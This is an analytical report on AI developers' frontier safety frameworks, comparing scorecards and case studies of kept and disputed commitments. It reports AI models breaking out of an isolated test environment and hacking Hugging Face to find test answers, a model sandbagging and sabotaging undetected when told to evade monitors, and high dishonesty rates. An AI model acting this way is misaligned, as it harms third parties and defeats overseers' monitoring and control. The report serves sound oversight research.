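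Part of the explanation is that frameworks do not address most of the harms in this domain. Reviewers of Meta cited incidents involving sexual companion chatbots and a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. xAI failed after reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. Alibaba Cloud performed better than reviewers expected on safety benchmarks, which measure, for example, how well a model refuses harmful requests. The low correlation is good evidence that a framework does not indicate how safe a company's products are for ordinary users, but weak evidence about whether the company manages catastrophic risks.

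Risk assessment is a fairer test, since dangerous-capability tests are among the main things companies promise in their frameworks. The rank correlation between risk-assessment grades and framework grades is 0.95 across all nine companies and 0.87 without the top three. The correlation is high partly because all four companies without a framework got an F for risk assessment. But among the five that have one, companies with better framework grades also tend to have better risk-assessment grades.

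That is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to use frameworks as a guide to conduct, although it concerns the quality of the frameworks rather than their breadth. The reviewers considered how measurable the thresholds were, who had authority to act on them and whether companies had weakened their promises, so a framework could cover many risks and still get a poor grade.

The reviewers also found that even the leaders had left out some of the more demanding tests. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model assessed in the index. In such a trial, researchers give only some participants access to the model and compare how well the two groups perform a dangerous task. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI reported that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.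 Decoupling could explain these gaps, but a simpler explanation is that such tests are slow and companies are in a hurry.

### Three companies that do not fit the pattern

Microsoft had one of the three lowest scores for risk identification, at 7%. Its framework tracks few of the risks that SaferAI looked for, gives no reasons for leaving out the others and describes almost no scenarios in which a model could cause harm. But Microsoft was one of the better performers on the White House indicators, meeting 22 of the 30, so an outsider who chose careful companies by the breadth of their frameworks would have missed it.

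Other parts of Microsoft's framework reflect its record better. The framework scored 28% on risk treatment, the third-highest of the twelve, partly because it sets out specific security measures for models with dangerous capabilities. These measures may reflect the company's long experience of protecting software and customers' data. A company can be good at security without thinking much about which new risks its models might create.

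xAI shows the opposite pattern. Its score for risk identification is 22%, the same as Google DeepMind's, largely because it is unusually specific about how a disaster might happen. It sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, the only risk model of this kind that Stelling and colleagues found in any framework. But xAI scored 5% on risk treatment, the lowest of all twelve. On security, the framework says little more than that the company has adopted appropriate standards.

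xAI did not sign the White House commitments, so it has no follow-through score. Its D- for risk assessment from the Future of Life Institute suggests that its detailed account of the risks did not lead to equally careful testing. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in the tests, including a lack of any data on whether the model could speed up AI research. The previous edition of the index, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, had already observed that xAI's framework set numerical thresholds without specifying how crossing one would lead to safeguards. The same edition described the framework's coverage as narrow, whereas SaferAI gave it 50% for coverage, twice the score of Microsoft or Meta. Experts evidently do not agree even on which frameworks are broad.

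Google DeepMind has the broadest framework by most measures. It is the only developer that covers all four risk areas SaferAI looked for, but it scored 12% on governance, the third-lowest result. In 2026, the index's reviewers also could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement. Google still came third for following through on its White House commitments and shares the top grade for risk assessment.

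Google DeepMind's record could mean that good governance matters less than SaferAI assumes, or that the company has effective internal procedures that its framework does not describe. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, 21% to 20%, because Meta made more explicit commitments. But on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research and other practice, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta scored 5%.

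### Other explanations for the correlations

The most obvious alternative explanation is that some companies have more people and money for this kind of work. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum met 74.4% of the indicators on average, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The comparison with SaferAI includes all six members and two non-members, NVIDIA and Cohere, which have the lowest follow-through and the lowest overall framework scores. The Forum also publishes guidance on putting frameworks into practice, so its members may get help with both their frameworks and their practice.

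Company size alone does not explain the pattern. Apple is far larger than Anthropic or OpenAI but had the worst follow-through of all sixteen companies, though it had less time than the others because it signed only five months before the evidence period ended. NVIDIA is also very large and met only half of the indicators. The leaders all build the most capable models and employ many people to work on safety and policy. Neither SaferAI nor Wang and colleagues collected figures on safety staff, so readers cannot use their scores to separate the effect of a framework from the effect of those employees.

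Early signatories of the White House commitments also did better, meeting 69.0% of the indicators, compared with 44.6% for the companies that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' practices were already closer to what the commitments required. But the early group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, which met only 36.7% of the indicators, so there is little sign that signing early mattered in itself.

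A second problem is that the evidence for conduct comes partly from the same documents as the evidence for frameworks. Wang and colleagues included safety frameworks among the company documents they used for scoring. Anthropic, for example, earned credit for a programme to detect insider threats because its security standard mentions one. Seven of the 30 indicators deal specifically with public reporting. A company that writes a great deal about safety will therefore tend to score well on both scorecards, whatever it does internally.

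The Future of Life Institute's grades have a similar weakness, because the same panel judged both frameworks and practice. A reviewer impressed by a company's framework might judge its incidents more leniently. The institute assigned reviewers to domains that matched their expertise, and not everyone graded every domain, which should reduce this effect. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the correlation would hold if different people had graded the two domains. Reviewers did criticise companies they otherwise rated highly, including Anthropic, which had the best grade for current harms but drew complaints about its military work.

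Timing is the most serious obstacle to a causal interpretation. The evidence on White House follow-through ends in December 2024, and five of the eight companies in the comparison (Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA) did not publish a framework until February 2025. Their frameworks can't have caused the earlier conduct, unless the companies were already following unpublished versions. For these five, the comparison tests whether companies that kept their earlier promises later wrote better frameworks, as signalling theory would predict.

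A better study would score frameworks and then measure the companies' conduct over the following year or two. The 2026 index's grades for practice came after SaferAI's assessment, as such a study requires, but only five companies with published frameworks appear in both. With five companies, two unrelated measures would produce a rank correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, more than one time in eight.

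## What developers did when a commitment came due

Scorecards average a company's record over dozens of promises. A single case is a poor guide to that record, but it can show in detail how a promise works, because outsiders can compare the promise's exact wording with what the company did once a model triggered it.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, raised many of the best-documented disputes. Its Watchtower site tracks changes to the companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the project's complaints against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google, OpenAI and xAI have each defended their conduct. Most of these disputes are over the meaning of a few words in the framework.

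### xAI's limit on dishonest models

xAI (2025) published the first full version of its framework on 20 August 2025. For one of its two risk areas, loss of control, xAI set a single numerical condition for deploying a model: "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. According to Gallagher, its dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. But the framework makes the limit a condition for "system deployment", in a sentence that has no exception for coding models. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. xAI had made a related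 point in the framework, that stronger hacking abilities increase the risk of a rogue AI.

xAI's breach is the clearest here, mainly because the company had committed to a specific number on a named test. If it had promised only to keep dishonesty at an acceptable level, it could have released the same model without breaking that promise.

The breach does not show that the model was dangerous. xAI's limit would have let it deploy a model that lied 49% of the time. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. If that is right, xAI could have kept its commitment and still done little about the risk the commitment was meant to address.

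xAI's next reported result was close to the limit. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, according to Gallagher. The limit may have led xAI to make the model more honest, but a single score can't show that. By April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), the company was using a modified version of MASK. A modified test may be easier or harder than the original, so the same 50% limit may no longer mean the same thing.

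### OpenAI's disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the rating was a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking benchmarks.

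Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating for cybersecurity means OpenAI has to meet a security standard and guard against misuse by customers before it releases the model externally. Before "large-scale internal deployment", it also has to guard against the model itself acting harmfully. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also conceded its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

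The framework's text supports the critics. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the column that describes the risk, but the next column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. A separate table, which covers risks that OpenAI was still researching, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in any tracked area. OpenAI's best counterargument is that this table lists only "potential" responses. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher cites two other commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who came to the same conclusion.

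Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The evidence in the system card is mixed:

- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
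- Irregular, a security company, gave the model a set of challenges that required it to plan and carry out attacks in many stages. It solved none of them.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model seldom deceived its users covertly but was very good at sabotage when told to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do something.

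OpenAI defended itself with the kind of argument Apollo warned about. The company may have been right about the model, but it interpreted an unclear rule and an uncertain measurement in its own favour, and no independent body had to agree before the release.

The case also shows how a longer list of risks can weaken a rule. OpenAI had added five "research categories" to its framework, including long-range autonomy, to study them without setting thresholds. A year later, it cited the absence of long-range autonomy, which is hard to measure, as a reason not to apply a safeguard in cybersecurity, which it could measure much better.

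### Google's duty to test an updated model

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

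When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that the public had access to a new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the old one.

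An improvement from 31% to 85% is hard to call immaterial, so the commitment probably applied. It is less clear whether Google broke it. In the wording Gallagher quotes, Google promised to run evaluations, not to publish them by the launch date, and its second answer was that it had run some. If so, Google may have kept the commitment while giving a misleading explanation of why it did not need to. An outsider cannot tell without seeing the evaluations and their dates.

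A higher ARC-AGI-2 score gave Google a reason to check whether the update was riskier, but it does not show that it was, because the benchmark measures general reasoning rather than a dangerous ability.

### OpenAI's added risk areas

The closest thing to a direct test of added breadth began on 28 May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. The new framework exists to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it covers four risk areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework tracks three: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement.

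The new document therefore extended OpenAI's published coverage in two main ways. It restored manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe risk. It also made loss of control a separate risk area. OpenAI had previously tracked only self-improvement, one possible route to loss of control, and had studied other routes as research categories. If adding a risk area changes what a company does, the change should be visible in the models OpenAI released next.

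The Midas Project looked at three OpenAI releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had described risk tiers from 1, for the least dangerous capabilities, to 3, for the most dangerous. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the system cards for all three releases gave no tier in any of four areas. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that California lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

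OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. It had said much the same when it announced the newer document in May (OpenAI, 2026). It did publish evaluations under the Preparedness Framework for GPT-5.6 and Astra.

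OpenAI promised less than the accusation implies. It wrote that it would estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", whereas Forlini describes a commitment to give each model a tier in all four areas, with particular mitigations for each tier. OpenAI's tables describe the tiers and give examples, but don't assign mitigations to them. Harmful manipulation has no table. OpenAI called its approach to that area "exploratory" and suggested that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand. The company also promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but those details would not necessarily include a tier.

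OpenAI therefore has a reasonable defence on the literal wording, but the gap in what readers could learn about the added risks is harder to defend. The table compares the two frameworks.

| Area in the newer framework | Tiers defined | Nearest area in the Preparedness Framework | Can a reader infer a tier from the older rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Cybersecurity | Yes, since Tier 3 has almost the same definition as Critical |
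| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Biological and chemical | Mostly, since Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | No |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | AI self-improvement, in part | No |

The missing tiers made little practical difference in the areas OpenAI had already been tracking. For example, a reader who knew that Astra was rated Critical for cybersecurity could work out that it belonged in Tier 3 for cyber offence. Readers had no older rating from which to infer a tier for manipulation or loss of control. The broader framework therefore produced no published rating in the two areas where it would have added information.

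OpenAI tested Astra for loss of control. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised tasks, but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

These results bear on which loss-of-control tier Astra belongs in. A Tier 1 model deceives only in narrow situations that testers have set up. A Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" across many kinds of evaluation, including those that monitor its reasoning, and can perform long tasks at about the level of a human expert. The results could support an argument for either tier, depending on how much weight one gives to "sometimes" and "reliably". OpenAI had much of the evidence for a rating but did not publish one.

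A rating matters because it forces a company to decide how serious a risk its evidence shows. A reader of the safety overview learns that monitoring has become less dependable, but not whether OpenAI considers this a new level of danger or what further decline would make it hold back a model. OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally or in the separate model reports that the framework requires. If so, the broader framework could have influenced its decisions without the system cards showing it.

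OpenAI attributes most of the extra alignment tests and monitoring that came with Astra to a serious incident in July and to Astra's own abilities, so it would also be wrong to credit the new framework with them. Nothing in the published record suggests that listing loss of control in May had changed much by then. Fourteen weeks passed between the framework and Astra's release, which is little time to develop a new kind of assessment but enough to publish a provisional tier.

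Anthropic, like OpenAI, has two documents. Gallagher writes that it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations, and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. When companies broaden the document that the law applies to and keep their operating rules in another, a longer list of risks may give outsiders very little information about how the companies operate.

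### The Hugging Face incident and the limits of a list

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

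Few events match a listed risk as closely as the break-in did. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had warned that a model able to get around its isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. One of the framework's research categories was models that undermine safeguards. About six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had also published the Frontier Governance Framework, which defined loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls, or doing on its own initiative what would count as theft if a person did it.

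Yet the tests ran with fewer protections than OpenAI gave its released products. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left its deployment safeguards off to measure what the models could do. Its Preparedness Framework calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse dangerous requests, since refusals can hide a dangerous ability.

That is a good reason to remove refusals, but not to leave a test unmonitored. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the monitoring system in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Staff also missed an earlier chance. One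 team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

The frameworks' scope helps explain why listing a risk did not lead to better-protected tests. OpenAI required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, which may not include capability tests. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to OpenAI's released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs because it considered those the most dangerous.

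This suggests that a framework's breadth also depends on how much of the company's work it covers, which a count of risk areas doesn't measure. In July, a framework with two risk areas that applied to every test, training run and release might have prevented more harm than one with four areas that applied mostly to products.

OpenAI tightened its testing rules only after the incident had caused harm. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools such as a web browser. It has also set clearer rules on who can stop a test, and staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI could have adopted these rules when it first wrote down the risk, although the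 frameworks may have prevented other incidents that nobody knows about.

### Commitments that companies acted on

Anthropic faced an early test of its framework in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, for a model that could substantially help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with tighter security and filters to block dangerous requests about such weapons.

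Anthropic could have called its evidence inconclusive and released Opus 4 under the old rules, and it had a commercial reason to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, later said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Opus 4 is good evidence that a specific commitment can lead a company to act against that pressure. However, the safeguards did not stop the release, so the case does not show what Anthropic would have done if complying had meant not releasing the model.

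OpenAI's Astra came closer to such a test. The Preparedness Framework is unusually strict about Critical models, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused only the activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, but the framework's word is "halt", which is stronger. On 18 August, many Astra workloads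 were still paused, while others that met the new controls had continued. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI's response was substantial but looser than its published rule. Whether it fulfilled the commitment depends on when OpenAI can be said to have specified a Critical standard. Its August and September announcements describe many new protections, but not a general standard that would also apply to the next Critical model. On 18 August it was still planning to revise the framework. OpenAI could argue that it had specified suitable controls internally and that any work meeting them could continue. On a stricter reading, it should have halted work first.

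OpenAI did publish evidence that the safeguards had improved. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, made such attempts in 56% of cases, and Astra made none. Both tests are OpenAI's own, and the second resembles an incident the company had just worked to prevent from recurring, so improvement on it may not carry over to a different kind of failure.

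OpenAI also acknowledged that the safeguards would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If the company had wanted only to look careful, it could have chosen measures that blocked less of this work.

The effect of the framework is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face incident, because both pushed OpenAI in the same direction that summer. The company's most visible sacrifice, a two-week pause in some of its training, followed the incident rather than the rating. Other steps followed the rating more directly. After 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring, previously required only for training and evaluations, to every use of Astra with tools. Its staff would probably not have taken the same steps at the same time without a written definition of Critical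 to apply.

OpenAI may also have been late to recognise that its models had reached the threshold. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that some AI safety experts saw the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol classified as High and locked away the prototype that had done most of the damage. If the experts were right, the duty to halt development arose several weeks before OpenAI acknowledged that it might apply.

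Anthropic's most recent delay was voluntary. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next major model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the decision. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, so it was under less of an obligation to wait than a year earlier.

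An outsider who judged Anthropic by its framework alone would have expected less caution after February. The delay may have had only a modest effect, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But a company's conduct also depends on its leaders, finances and public pressure, none of which appear in its list of risks.

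### The cases compared

The table sets out whether the company had listed the risk, how precisely it had defined the trigger, and whether it kept the commitment. Several entries are judgements that the companies would dispute.

| Case | Risk listed | Trigger precise | Commitment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Yes | Yes, a number on a named test | No, on the plain wording |
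| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Yes, but long-range autonomy only as a research category | Partly | Probably not, though OpenAI disputes this |
| Google, Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | Yes, but the dispute is about when to test | Partly, since "material" has no fixed meaning | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (June to September 2026) | Yes, four areas | No, with exploratory tiers for one area and none for another | Arguably on the wording, but with no published tiers |
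| OpenAI, tests behind the Hugging Face incident (July 2026) | Yes | No, since it was unclear whether the rules covered tests | Unclear, but protections were inadequate |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes, by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (August to September 2026) | Yes | Partly | In part, with a slowdown rather than a full halt |
| Anthropic, training delay (November 2026) | Not applicable | No trigger | No commitment required it |

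In every case where a commitment applied, the company had already listed the relevant risk. Listing a risk therefore cannot explain why Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 while xAI ignored its own limit. Precision does not explain the difference either, since xAI had the most precise trigger and the clearest breach. Precision did make the breach easy to establish, whereas the vaguer commitments led to disputes that outsiders could not settle.

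The cases are also a biased sample. Watchdogs look for violations, and a commitment that a company keeps seldom becomes news. Complaints accumulate against companies that make many commitments, even if they keep most of them. To estimate follow-through, researchers would have to list every commitment that came due at each company, including those that caused no controversy.

The examples of good conduct have the opposite bias, because they come mainly from the companies' own announcements. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publicise their precautions and described them in their own terms. A company that recognised a threshold and decided to ignore it would have no reason to say so.

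Companies without frameworks do not appear in the table, because the Midas Project could not accuse DeepSeek, for example, of breaking a limit the company had never set. OpenAI appears four times partly because it has published two frameworks, detailed system cards and long accounts of its own failures.

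## What happens to commitments when frameworks are revised

A developer that finds a commitment inconvenient can rewrite it instead of breaking it. xAI broke its limit on dishonest models a week after publishing it, and in June 2026 replaced the limit with a general test of whether each risk is acceptable. Later xAI models can't breach the old limit, however dishonest they are, because it no longer applies. According to Zhu, xAI published no account of the change.

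An outsider who judges a company by its safety framework needs to know how long the framework's commitments tend to last and whether the company will point out any changes to them. Zhu's September 2026 study is the first to measure either systematically.

### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu gathered the public versions of the twelve frameworks and any explanations the companies had written for their revisions. Seven companies had issued more than one version. Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions, matched each commitment in the earlier version with its counterpart in the later one, and then looked for new commitments. This gave 710 instances, counting a commitment once for each pair in which it appeared.

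Each instance has one of six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added or relocated, which means that the commitment survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted a change as material only if it altered at least one of these:

- what the commitment covers
- what triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds, as when "must" becomes "may"
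- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a test result

If a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu coded it as weakened.

The next step was to ask what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision and nothing else. Zhu called a change announced if this reader could tell that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its type but not the direction or substance, and silent if the account did not identify it at all. The silent revision rate has two forms:

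strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

xAI explained none of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs. These contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent, 134 partially announced and 140 announced. The strict rate is therefore 252 / 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 / 392, or 30%.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share is still 70% without the mixed changes. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, so a commitment was about as likely to be weaker or missing after a revision as to be unchanged.

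Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings in their accounts. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger. That would fit decoupling, although Zhu notes that the people who write these accounts may be keener to describe new things they have built.

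The gap between 70% and 52% is only suggestive, because Zhu's significance test treats every change as independent even though dozens come from the same revision. As a cruder check, weakenings were more often unidentified in seven of the eight pairs. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, at least seven would go this way about one time in 28. However, the difference in one of those seven pairs was only two percentage points.

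The study's main limitation is that language models did all of the independent coding. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, and Zhu reviewed the results. The same model then recoded everything three times without access to the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 instances on which any of these runs differed, and fresh copies of the model coded those again. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No second person checked the work. Zhu held the hypothesis and also wrote the coding rules, and all the models came from Anthropic, whose own framework was in the sample.

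The checks support the findings on weakening better than those on whether companies announced the changes. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The two other Claude models reached 0.92 against Zhu's codes on the outcome of each change, but only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced it, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu reworked the disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%.

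The rates also leave out the best-documented revisions. Anthropic published redlines, copies of the framework with every edit marked, for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose accounts left two of them unclear.

### More commitments, weaker commitments

The table gives Zhu's counts for ten of the twelve pairs, leaving out two minor xAI revisions.

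| New version | Commitments in the old version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI (August 2025) | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
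| Meta 2 (April 2026) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI (June 2026) | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver 2.0 (July 2026) | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |

Breadth, counted as the number of commitments, can grow while existing commitments get weaker. Anthropic's version 3.0 added 26 commitments, more than any other revision except Meta's, but it weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the 69 it already had and strengthened only four. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 added 11 and strengthened more of its existing commitments than it weakened.

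Revisions that added more commitments also tended, if anything, to weaken more. Across all twelve pairs, the rank correlation between additions and weakenings, each as a share of the old version's commitments, is about 0.55. This falls just short of statistical significance and probably means only that large rewrites make more changes of every kind.

Counting how many commitments were strengthened or weakened can miss an important loss. Meta's 2026 revision more than doubled its commitments and strengthened slightly more than it weakened, but the 11 it weakened included its central promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Meta now allows release if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate, a change it stated plainly in its change log. Zhu's counts give this change the same weight as a longer interval between meetings.

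### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for them. Version 2.0 began to loosen this commitment well before 2026. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and two senior officials could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.0 kept a narrower promise to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than Anthropic had.

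Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February 2026, removed the remaining unilateral commitment. The policy attributes this to a collective action problem: if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to a new roadmap of public safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a new report every three to six months on the risks of its models.

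Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they left a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not show whether the risk was low or high. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that no single company could put in place some of the safeguards that later thresholds might require. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it argued that this would have defeated the purpose.

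Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, and in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he argues from what he saw the old policy do inside Anthropic. He thinks the rules on biological and chemical weapons worked because they were ambitious but achievable. They got many teams with other priorities to cooperate on filters that Anthropic would not otherwise have made so robust. The next level seemed to require protecting models from theft by states, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to do that without stopping development, possibly for years, so the requirement created little urgency but did create pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

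Karnofsky has an interest in defending a policy he wrote for his employer, but some of what he says counts against Anthropic. He concedes that the company let people believe its commitments were more binding than they were. He also writes that he does not expect any leading AI company to pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, the commitment to pause was a poor guide to Anthropic's conduct even while it was in effect.

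Karnofsky's critics object mainly to the broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The discussion also includes the argument that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

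A commenter raised a different objection to the collective-action argument, which is that a company's caution can change. If a cautious developer speeds up to match a reckless one, it loses the caution that made its lead worth protecting. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

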